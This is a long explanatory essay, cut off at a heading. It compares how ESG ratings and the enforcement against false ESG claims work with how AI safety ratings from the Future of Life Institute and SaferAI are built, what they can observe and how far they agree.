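If money follows ratings, highly rated companies could use cheaper funding to grow faster than their rivals, or companies with low ratings could improve to attract investors. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) looked for both effects after 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of American companies between 2013 and 2020.

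One study found that, of five major ratings, only MSCI's helped to explain what American ESG funds held, so disagreement between raters did less to spread these funds' money across different companies than one might expect. ESG funds owned 17.1% more of a company two years after an upgrade than just before it, and 13.1% less two years after a downgrade. The slow response suggests that managers were keeping their funds in line with ESG rules, since a manager who took a downgrade as bad news about profits would sell at once.

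These percentages are changes to a very small holding. ESG funds owned an average of about 0.063% of each company, which is $6.3 million of a company worth $10 billion. An upgrade would add about $1.1 million to that, and a downgrade would remove about $0.8 million.

The share price moved much more. In the year after a downgrade, shares did 2.37% worse than expected, a loss of $237 million for the same company. MIT Sloan (2026) reports a similar drop of about 2.8% in the year after MSCI downgrades. Sales of $0.8 million can hardly explain a loss of that size. Either many other investors also follow MSCI, or part of the fall reflects the problems that led to the downgrade. Upgrades affected prices less.

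The MIT research also suggests that some companies escape the penalty. It alleges that MSCI's review committees block some rating changes that the data support, possibly to spare investors the cost of trading. MSCI denies systematically suppressing changes. It says clients can see the scores before any committee adjustment, and that at least 25% of its ratings change each year.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found that rating changes had no effect on companies' investment in buildings and equipment over the next two years. Companies also did not significantly change how they managed environmental or social issues. Their governance improved after a downgrade and worsened after an upgrade. The researchers speculate that governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social ones.

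The governance result relies on MSCI's own scores for how companies manage these issues, so it has the same weakness as the loan studies. Some of the pattern could also be chance, because an error can push a company's score just below a threshold and trigger a downgrade, and the company then seems to improve when the error disappears. The study of Sustainalytics' changing weights found nearly the opposite pattern, perhaps because companies could often raise the environmental scores it tracked by producing a document.

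Other evidence is more encouraging for ESG investing. Davani, in *The Effects of ESG Ratings on Firms' Financial Decisions*, compared companies just above and below a rating cut-off, whose conduct should be almost the same. Those with higher ratings had more ESG investors and a lower perceived cost of raising money from shareholders, so higher ratings do seem to benefit companies. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel also cite a 2022 study by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, which found that companies improved their environmental and social practices after negative news coverage of them. A news story about a chemical leak identifies what to fix much more precisely than a rating drop from A to BBB does, and a company can't easily answer the story with a new policy document.

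A less hopeful possibility is that investors reward companies for promises. Bams and Kroft (2023) argue in a draft paper that socially responsible investors accidentally favour companies with high ratings and poor sustainable performance, because the improvements these companies promise don't appear even 15 years later. They estimate that these investors' portfolios are less sustainable than the market as a whole, and that companies can raise money more cheaply by inflating their ratings. The compliance records of companies held by ESG funds don't support a claim this strong, since they weren't consistently worse than those of companies held by other funds.

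### Bonuses for executives

When a board ties part of an executive's bonus to ESG, shareholders directly reward the person who makes the decisions, so a small sum can have a large effect. If 10% of a chief executive's $2 million bonus depends on an ESG score, she has $200,000 of her own pay at stake. By comparison, Crown's one-notch discount on an average loan would save her whole company $124,000.

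A board that ties executive pay to sustainability can choose a measure that is hard to fake, such as measured emissions or deaths at work, or one that is easier to manage, such as a rating or the number of new programmes. Du and colleagues found that banks whose executive pay included sustainability measures made more sustainability-linked loans. They treat such pay as a sign that a bank is committed to ESG. A committed bank might well have made the loans anyway, so the result doesn't prove that the bonuses worked.

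Even if they did, the increase was in the number of loans with a sustainability label. Banks often make these loans to companies they already lend to, and Kim and colleagues warn that the bank and the borrower can relabel an existing credit line. An executive whose bonus depended on the volume of sustainable lending could earn it that way without any borrower changing its practices.

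## How regulators responded to false claims and unreliable ratings

A bank that relabels a credit line, or a fund that exaggerates its ESG research, can be rewarded for good conduct without behaving well. Regulators have fined financial companies for false ESG claims and, more recently, required raters to get permission to operate. Regulators can use these measures to punish false statements and improve how raters are run, but it is less clear that the measures do much about a company that truthfully publishes a policy and gets a higher score than its conduct deserves.

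### What American investment advisers claimed

The best-known American cases involve investment advisers, the firms that choose what funds buy. In May 2022, BNY Mellon Investment Adviser agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to the SEC (2022), the adviser had stated or implied for more than three years that every investment in certain funds had undergone an ESG quality review, but many had no review score when the funds bought them.

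Norton Rose Fulbright's *US SEC settlement demonstrates the risks to investment advisers* reports that 67 of the 185 investments one fund made between January 2019 and March 2021 had no score. These made up nearly a quarter of the fund's net assets, according to Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Charged for Misrepresenting ESG Review Process* (2022). The case began with an SEC examination, a routine check of an adviser's records. The adviser's compliance staff did not learn of the missing reviews until March 2020, and by the SEC's dates the misleading statements continued for another year and a half.

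Goldman Sachs Asset Management paid $4 million in November 2022 over failures to follow its own rules for ESG research. Staff were supposed to fill in an ESG questionnaire about each company before choosing it for certain portfolios. The SEC (2022) found that they had completed many of the questionnaires after making the choice, and had relied on older research that often didn't follow the required method. One product had no written policy on ESG research for more than a year. Goldman had meanwhile described its procedures to the funds' trustees and to intermediaries.

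DWS, the fund management arm of Deutsche Bank, had advertised that ESG was in its "DNA". The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) reports that the American subsidiary failed to carry out parts of its global ESG policy from August 2018 until late 2021. The penalty for this was $19 million, and the other $6 million was for inadequate controls against money laundering. Desiree Fixler, a former head of sustainability at DWS, brought the problem to light by going public with her concerns after the company dismissed her in 2021.

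In November 2024, Invesco Advisers paid $17.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled clients about ESG. Between 2020 and 2022, it told them that 70% to 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated". Much of that money was in passive funds that tracked an index and did not consider ESG, according to FX News Group's *Invesco Advisers to pay $17.5M penalty to settle SEC charges*. Invesco also had no written policy defining ESG integration, according to Net Zero News' *SEC orders Invesco to pay $17.5M over misleading investors about ESG assets*, so its staff had no fixed standard for checking the percentage. The claim appeared in presentations to fund boards and proposals to prospective clients, according to the SEC's order as quoted in a database at NYU.

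In a smaller case, WisdomTree paid $4 million because its ESG funds invested in fossil fuel and tobacco companies, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Invesco $17.5 Million for Misleading ESG Investing Claims*. WisdomTree's own criteria ruled out tobacco companies, so the SEC didn't have to decide whether an ESG fund may own one.

BNY Mellon's adviser, Goldman and DWS all settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence. A company may settle simply because a trial would cost more than the penalty.

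### Cases in Germany and Australia

DWS also faced a criminal investigation in Germany. Police searched its Frankfurt offices in May 2022, and in April 2025 prosecutors fined it €25 million. They concluded that the company's claims, such as that it was a leader in ESG, did not match what it was doing.

In Australia, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) took three investment companies to the Federal Court. These cases mostly concerned which companies the funds held, rather than how staff had researched them:

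- Mercer, a pension provider, said that its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol or gambling. The options held 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol companies and 19 gambling companies. The court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million in August 2024.
- Vanguard said that it screened the bonds in an "ethically conscious" index fund. Nobody had researched or screened about 74% of the fund's securities by market value. Vanguard reported the problem to ASIC itself, and the court set a penalty of A$12.9 million in September 2024.
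- Active Super, another pension fund, said it had eliminated investments in gambling, coal mining, oil tar sands and Russia, yet it still had money in all four. The court ordered it to pay A$10.5 million in March 2025.

Active Super contested the case, arguing that it held some of the shares only through pooled funds run by other managers. Many funds might be tempted to use the same argument. The judge largely rejected it, because an ordinary customer who reads that a fund has no money in coal would not expect the fund to hold coal shares indirectly.

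### What the authorities had to prove

In each of these cases, regulators compared what a firm had said with what it did, which they could do with ordinary evidence such as dates on questionnaires, lists of holdings and missing scores. They did not have to show whether a company was sustainable. If they had needed to prove that a portfolio was unsustainable, the defence could have produced a favourable rating from at least one rater, because raters disagree so widely.

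Regulators often don't have to prove dishonesty. Vinson & Elkins' *SEC Charges Investment Advisor with ESG Disclosure Violations* notes that none of the charges against BNY Mellon's adviser required fraudulent intent. This makes cases much easier to bring, since a large firm can make a false statement without any one employee knowing it is false. For example, the marketing department may write that every investment goes through a review, unaware that the research team skips a third of them.

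This approach lets a firm avoid liability by promising less. Suppose one fund promises to review every company it buys and reviews 90% of them, while another promises only to "consider ESG factors where relevant" and reviews 10%. The first fund does far more research but faces far more legal risk. Any published policy, including an AI developer's safety framework, carries the least legal risk for its author when it makes no commitment that anyone could check.

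A firm can also fix the problem without changing what it invests in. Goldman could have followed its policy by completing the same questionnaires a few weeks earlier and then buying the same shares. That would have been an improvement, because an analyst who fills in the form first might occasionally change her mind. But this kind of enforcement mainly makes firms follow their stated process, which they can do without affecting anyone's emissions.

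The SEC's case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, dealt more directly with actual conduct, since it depended on the condition of a dam as well as on Vale's paperwork. The dam, at Brumadinho, collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC sued only after the collapse, alleging in 2022 that Vale had obtained fraudulent certificates of the dam's stability while assuring investors, partly through its sustainability reports, that its dams were safe. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023.

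In most of the other cases, regulators punished funds, even though the companies those funds invest in also gain from flattering disclosures. This is partly because securities regulators supervise investment advisers closely and have much less reason to inspect factories. Fining the funds did little to make the material that raters rely on more accurate.

### Whether the penalties were large enough to matter

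A fund manager earns a percentage of the money in its funds, so one way to judge a penalty is to calculate how much money would generate enough fees to cover it. The table uses an illustrative annual fee of 0.5%.

| Case | Penalty | Assets that would earn this in a year |
|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon's adviser | $1.5 million | $300 million |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management | $4 million | $800 million |
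| Invesco | $17.5 million | $3.5 billion |
| DWS (SEC penalty for ESG claims) | $19 million | $3.8 billion |

Invesco managed about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2022. If its claims about ESG raised its assets by as little as 0.25%, one year of extra fees would roughly equal the penalty. Nobody knows how much money the claims brought in, and fee income isn't pure profit, but the penalty could plausibly have been smaller than the gain.

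Firms also have to consider the chance that nobody will catch them. A false claim fails to pay, on average, only if:

chance of being caught × penalty > extra assets × fee × years

If a misleading label attracts $2 billion in investments for three years at an annual fee of 0.5%, the firm earns $30 million in fees. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh those fees on average, which is about eight times the largest penalty in the table.

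The formula counts the fine but not the other costs of a scandal. When newspapers reported the American investigation of DWS in August 2021, the company's shares fell by more than a tenth in a day. DWS was worth roughly €8 billion, so the fall erased over €800 million, many times what it later paid in America and Germany combined. Some investors may have sold because they feared larger fines. Even so, a listed fund manager probably has more to fear from its clients and shareholders than from a regulator's standard penalty.

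Direct evidence that enforcement changed behaviour is scarce. The SEC acknowledged that BNY Mellon's adviser promptly took steps to fix the problem, but regulators had already caught that firm. It is harder to tell whether enforcement made other firms more careful, because regulators were tightening the rules on fund names and investors were taking money out of American ESG funds during the same years. A fund that dropped the word "sustainable" in 2025 could have been responding to enforcement, the naming rules or the withdrawals.

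### New rules for fund names

Regulators can prevent some misleading claims by setting conditions that companies must meet before making a claim. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market regulation in the European Union, issued guidelines on fund names in 2024. Under these guidelines, a fund with a term such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in its name should use at least 80% of its investments to meet the environmental or social goals it describes.

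The guidelines also bar funds with environmental or general sustainability terms in their names from investing in certain companies, including tobacco growers, companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from hard coal, and those that earn at least 10% from oil. The rules applied to new funds from November 2024 and to existing ones from May 2025.

This goes further than the enforcement cases because a manager can't avoid an exclusion by writing a vaguer prospectus. The limits are crude, but anyone with a list of holdings and revenue figures can check them. The 80% test is weaker, since the manager has considerable freedom to decide what counts as meeting the fund's goals.

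A manager with an ESG fund that held too many oil companies could sell the shares or change the fund's name. Managers renamed hundreds of European funds around the deadline, many by removing the ESG term. An investor choosing a fund today is therefore less likely to find a large oil company in one called "sustainable". But a fund that changed only its name kept its oil shares, so the rule did not necessarily make investments cleaner.

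The SEC adopted a similar 80% rule in 2023 for fund names that suggest a particular focus, including ESG. In March 2025, it postponed the deadline for larger fund groups by six months, to June 2026.

### The American reversal and the turn to silence

By then, American policy had changed direction. The SEC had closed its climate and ESG task force in 2024, a few months before it announced the Invesco case. In March 2025, under a new administration, it stopped defending its own climate disclosure rule in court. Republican-led states had already begun to penalise financial companies for acting on ESG concerns. A 2021 Texas law, for example, ordered state funds to sell their shares in financial companies that boycotted the energy industry.

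In September 2024, an Australian court penalised Vanguard for screening fewer bonds than it had claimed. In November, Texas and ten other states sued Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street for doing too much on climate, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to press coal companies to produce less.

Companies can reduce their risk of enforcement by saying less about their ESG work, a practice often called greenhushing. In 2022, the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies with net-zero targets and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets beyond the minimum. The survey predates most of the fines, so fear of enforcement can't be the whole explanation. Companies may also have wanted to avoid criticism from campaigners or politicians.

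Silence does no harm if it replaces false claims, but liability can also discourage honest ones. Suppose a careful company publishes 200 separate ESG claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong through somebody's carelessness. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

With 20 claims, it would be 18%. Regulators are unlikely to pursue trivial mistakes, so the legal risk is much lower than these figures. It is still a problem that companies take on more legal risk when they give outsiders more claims to check.

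A company that removes its emissions figures from public view could lose points with raters such as Refinitiv. Some companies may respond by giving raters information they no longer publish, through private questionnaires and comment portals. That would protect their scores but make the scores harder for journalists and researchers to check.

### How the European Union regulates raters

Penalties for false claims don't stop a rater from honestly producing a poor rating. In November 2021, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national market regulators, published ten recommendations on this problem. It suggested that regulators pay more attention to raters, and that raters adopt written procedures, disclose their methods and manage their conflicts of interest. It also asked investors to examine the ratings they use, and rated companies to make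 their data easier to obtain. The recommendations have no legal force, but they became the model for binding rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) is the most important of these responses. It covers ratings that use an established method and a defined ranking system, whatever their maker calls them. A rater based in the EU needs authorisation from ESMA, which can demand information, inspect its offices and impose fines. ESMA can also withdraw authorisation from a rater that lied to obtain it or seriously broke the rules. Academics and journalists who publish ratings for non-commercial purposes are exempt, as are non-profit organisations that charge neither their readers nor the companies they rate.

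Many of the largest raters are American. They can sell ratings in the EU through an authorised company in the same group, which must take full responsibility for those ratings. The EU can also accept ratings from a country whose regulation it considers equivalent, and smaller foreign raters can apply to ESMA for recognition.

To limit conflicts of interest, the EU bars ESG raters from offering consulting, auditing or credit ratings from the same legal entity. A rater may be able to keep some other businesses in-house if it shows that they operate independently. If one of them is an index business, ESMA decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports that the EU added detailed requirements in July 2026.

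Separate legal entities can still have the same owner. Li and colleagues found that ESG ratings rose for customers of Moody's and S&P Global after those groups bought the raters. An analyst may know which customers matter to the group even if a different subsidiary sells the credit ratings. Separation makes it harder for one business to instruct the other, but the group still has an interest in keeping those customers happy.

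Rated companies also gain rights. A rater has to notify a company before rating it for the first time, and the company can ask to see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors. The company must not influence the method or the result. This limit will take some enforcing, because a company may correct facts and dispute the method in the same email. For example, it might correct its injury figures and also argue that a contractor's death shouldn't count.

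Most of the remaining obligations concern disclosure. A rater has to publish its methods, main assumptions and limitations, and say whether a rating measures risk to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both. MSCI's chief executive conceded that ordinary investors in ESG funds do not know that its ratings measure risk. The disclosures could help those investors if they read them.

The regulation deliberately leaves the choice of method to the rater, stating that it "should not interfere with ESG rating methodologies or the content of ESG ratings". Raters must still use rigorous, systematic methods that they can justify, and must review them at least once a year. A rater could therefore keep giving points for a published anti-corruption policy, provided that it explained the rule clearly and applied it consistently.

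### Where authorisation stands in late 2026

The regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, but it is too early to say what it has achieved. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) gave existing medium and large raters until 2 August to announce that they intended to apply, and until 2 November to do so. Small raters had until 2 November to notify ESMA. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, existing raters that didn't apply in time have to stop providing ratings in the EU. The others can continue while ESMA considers their applications.

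No rater had authorisation when the rules took effect, as Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation* noted. Six weeks later, ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026), dated 13 August, named the first 13 raters, including five from Germany and four from Italy. All 13 registered under a lighter three-year regime for small firms. The list did not include MSCI or any other large international rater.

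ESMA has 25 working days to check whether an application is complete, then 90 to decide, or 120 in more complicated cases. For a complete application that arrived on 2 November, the decision is due by about mid-April or late May 2027, ignoring public holidays. If ESMA misses its deadline, the application counts as rejected. ESMA's 2027 work programme includes processing the applications and starting to supervise the raters, according to Vesti.bg's *Криптото под лупа*, a Bulgarian news report.

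Until then, European investors can buy ratings from a rater that has applied for approval but that no regulator has approved. Studies of whether the regulation improved ratings or reduced disagreement will need data from 2027 or later.

### Britain and Japan

The United Kingdom is about two years behind. Its Financial Conduct Authority supported regulating raters as early as 2022, when it called for a globally consistent approach based on IOSCO's recommendations. It published its final rules, *PS26/22*, on 3 November 2026. Raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028.

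The British rules resemble the European ones. Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026) explains that a rater must give a company at least two business days' notice before first publishing a rating of it, and must let the company comment on factual accuracy. Raters must also control their conflicts of interest, even those they disclose. The FCA does not prescribe a rating method either.

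Japan's Financial Services Agency published a voluntary code of conduct for ESG raters in December 2022, with principles on quality, independence, transparency and communication with rated companies. Raters that sign up agree to follow each principle or explain why they don't. The code was much faster to introduce than a licensing system, but a rater that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to sign.

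### Whether regulators should prescribe a method

All of these rules leave raters free to disagree. One objection is that investors will get better explanations of ratings that still conflict. In the EU, a rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores must disclose the weight of each. The example below shows how an investor could use that information.

| | Environmental | Social | Governance | Weights | Overall rating |
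|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 6.8 |
| Rater B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 20%, 40%, 40% | 5.2 |

An investor who cares equally about the three areas can recalculate both ratings as simple averages, 6.0 and 5.0. The gap shrinks from 1.6 to 1.0, and the investor can see that the raters mainly disagree about the company's environmental record. She still can't tell which environmental score, 8 or 4, is more accurate.

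*Aggregate Confusion* found that differences in weight caused little of the divergence between ratings, so real investors would usually gain less from seeing the weights than this example suggests. Disclosing how each score was measured would help more, but only for investors with time to compare two long documents on a topic such as water management, and they could have done much of the research themselves.

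The alternative is to make every rater use the same method, which would reduce disagreement but could also make ratings less accurate. In the earlier example, the four raters' errors each had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with one another. Suppose a mandatory method raises that correlation to 0.9 because all the raters repeat the same mistakes.

| | Free choice of method | Mandatory method |
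|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Variance of the difference between two raters | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Error variance of the four-rater average | 0.475 | 0.925 |

Disagreement among the raters falls by six-sevenths, but the error in their average nearly doubles. To make the average more accurate than before, the mandatory method would have to cut each rater's error variance from 1 to below about 0.51. These numbers are invented, but any regulator that judged its policy by how well raters agreed could make the ratings worse without noticing.

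Berg, Jay and colleagues warn that a mandatory method could also make its mistakes hard to correct. A regulator would have to consult and redraft the rules to replace an indicator that rewards worthless policies. Companies that had already paid for those policies would have good reason to object, because they would lose points under a better indicator.

The case for a common standard is much stronger for plain facts, such as who chairs the board. A standard definition of a workplace injury, combined with outside checks, could remove errors without requiring raters to agree on how much injuries should matter.

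The EU relied partly on a separate law on corporate sustainability reporting, which it describes in its ESG rating regulation as a way to improve the data that raters use. But it has since exempted most of the companies that law would originally have covered, so raters will still depend largely on voluntary disclosures and estimates for those companies.

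## How AI safety ratings are made and what they can see

Much like ESG raters, AI safety raters rely on public documents and questionnaires, and they can't require companies to disclose more. Two of the most detailed ratings come from non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, which are both fairly open about what they can't see.

### Nine developers, 37 indicators, seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broader of the two. Its summer edition, published in July, grades nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. It grades them on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, existential safety, covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

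Until 3 June 2026, the institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results (scores on standard tests). They also sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the material by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts on AI and its governance.

Each expert graded the companies in the domains he or she knew best, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The grades follow an absolute standard, whereas MSCI compares companies with others in their industry. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert could base a risk assessment grade mainly on outside testing and another on the company's own tests. The rest is simple averaging:

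domain score = average of the experts' grades

overall score = average of the six domain scores

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
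| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Small changes in score can change a letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the institute's text gives OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place. If four experts graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 1/(4 × 6), or about 0.04, enough to raise its grade to a C+. MSCI added a buffer around its letter thresholds to deal with such small movements.

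The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how far the seven experts disagreed. The experts may also share a bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. That could make all the grades harsher without changing the order of the companies much, though the order could change if the experts also prefer companies that talk about risk the way they do.

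### How much of the grade comes from documents

By the institute's own definitions, 13 of the 37 indicators mainly reward a company for publishing, signing or answering something:

- Eight concern publication, for example of a model's standing instructions, a whistleblowing policy or safety research.
- Three concern signatures, on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and a 2025 statement on superintelligence.
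- Two concern answers, to the institute's survey and to a reporting exercise run by the G7 countries.

Another five assess the content of documents, with four covering safety frameworks and one covering the quality of whistleblowing policies. That makes 18 indicators, or about half, that depend on what a company writes or signs. Only four are benchmark results. The other 15 are a mixture, including outside testing before release, watermarks on AI-generated content and the company's record of serious incidents. One could group a few indicators differently, since publishing good safety research takes real work, but the broad split would stay about the same.

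Each domain counts equally toward the overall grade, whether it has four indicators or ten, so the number of indicators of a given type doesn't show how much they influence the grade. If the experts had weighted every indicator in a domain equally, the 18 document indicators would have determined 51% of the overall grade. The four benchmarks, which all belong to the current harms domain, would have determined (4/9) × (1/6), or 7%. The experts chose their own weights, so the actual shares are unknown.

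The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It is an odd thing to include, because a company can earn credit for endorsing the ban, or lose credit for opposing it on policy grounds, without making its current models any safer or more dangerous.

Companies without a published safety framework can also get some credit for signing safety commitments. The institute reports that this was all that raised the safety framework scores of DeepSeek and Mistral, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also got a small extra credit for having dedicated safety teams. None of the four got more than a D−, and one expert on the panel dismissed the commitments as generic.

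The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its first recommendation to Mistral and DeepSeek is to publish a safety framework and a governance structure. A company could follow this advice by thinking hard about its risks for six months, or by adapting a competitor's framework in a week. Compliance with some other recommendations would be hard to fake, such as the recommendation that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisory group.

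### Companies that didn't answer

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For instance, it doesn't try to rate how well developers protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose what they spend on that protection.

Whether a company answers the survey could greatly affect its rank. The five companies that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. This was the first time xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

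Survey engagement is an indicator, but it is only one of 37 and can't explain much of the gap. A completed survey also gives the experts facts they would otherwise lack, which could raise a company's scores on several other indicators. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. All three explanations are probably true to some extent, but the grades don't show how much each contributes. ESG researchers had the same problem with raters that mark companies down for unanswered questions.

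A questionnaire can also do some good inside a company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that a manager who has to report that the company has no whistleblowing policy will ask why.

Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight developers, which let customers download and modify their models. It told Axios that customers can then build in the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. The complaint is fair for some indicators, because the institute grades companies on preventing the removal of safeguards, which is hard for a company that has given away its model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai also releases open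 models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and it came fifth.

### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

SaferAI rates only what developers promise. Its researchers read the safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored each on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

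SaferAI scores a framework 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial coverage with few details, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided up the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI has published its reasons for all 780 scores, which makes its ratings much easier to check than those of a panel with confidential grades.

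One criterion rates how often a company says it will repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities, so a single clear sentence can earn a high score whether or not anyone runs the tests. Anthropic scored 100% because its framework set both a time interval and an amount of additional computing power that would trigger new tests. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

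The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these groups, and its average of 34% was the highest overall. OpenAI followed with 33%, then the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each had 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each had 16%, Magic had 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

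These percentages measure companies against an aspirational standard that Stelling and colleagues deliberately took from industries with decades of practice, so they shouldn't be read as levels of safety. It is more useful to compare the median score of 18% with the 54% they estimate a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. The low scores therefore can't be due only to the difficulty of the problem.

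On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring promise came from a company other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company with less capable models can promise more because it faces less pressure to act on its promises. If the second explanation is right, a high score may partly reflect that lack of pressure.

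SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third in SaferAI's ratings. It discloses this, and the scores might be fair, since people who know what a good framework contains are likely to help write a good one. But the European Union has barred ESG raters from offering consulting through the legal entity that issues their ratings, because of conflicts like this.

The paper describes two larger limits. It scores whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. Companies also don't always keep their promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

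SaferAI's earlier system, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, graded companies out of 5, and its first ratings used research papers and other public material as well as frameworks. Stelling and colleagues dropped the extra material partly because large developers publish more, which could bias the results in their favour. ESG ratings may be biased in the same way towards companies with large reporting teams. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores given here predate that update and cover the version of Anthropic's framework in force until February 2026.

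Other raters measure something narrower or rate companies less often. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in October 2023, scores openness, so a developer can do well by candidly describing a risky model. An April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley covered developers' risk management, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

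### How far the two raters agree

Only five companies appear in both sets of scores. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, is the closest in time to SaferAI's scores. The table also includes the summer grades. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the five companies.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Institute, winter 2025 | Institute, summer 2026 |
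|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | C+ (1) | C+ (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | C+ (2) | C (2) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | D (5) | D+ (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | C (3) | C (3) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | D (4) | F (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. With n companies, and d for the difference between a company's two ranks, it is:

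ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

For the winter grades, the differences are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. For the summer grades it is 0.90.

Both figures are higher than the average of 0.54 that Berg and colleagues found between ESG raters, but five companies are far too few to support that comparison. They can be ordered in only 120 ways, and a random order would match the winter grades at least this well 12% of the time and the summer grades 4% of the time. Only two more percentage points from SaferAI would also have moved Google DeepMind above Meta, raising the winter correlation to 0.90 and the summer one to 1.

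The two ratings aren't independent either. In its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators developed by SaferAI and evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's own experts do the grading, but they see much of the same material as SaferAI. As with ESG raters that share sources, agreement between the two in this domain is weak evidence that either is right.

The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind arises largely because the raters cover different things, which is called scope divergence in ESG ratings. Stelling and colleagues note that a third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. AI Lab Watch and the institute also credit safety research and other work outside the framework, and Google DeepMind does a lot of this work. SaferAI does not count it, and found Meta's promises about modelling risks more explicit. A reader who knows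 what each rater covers can make sense of both results.

### Grades compared with tests

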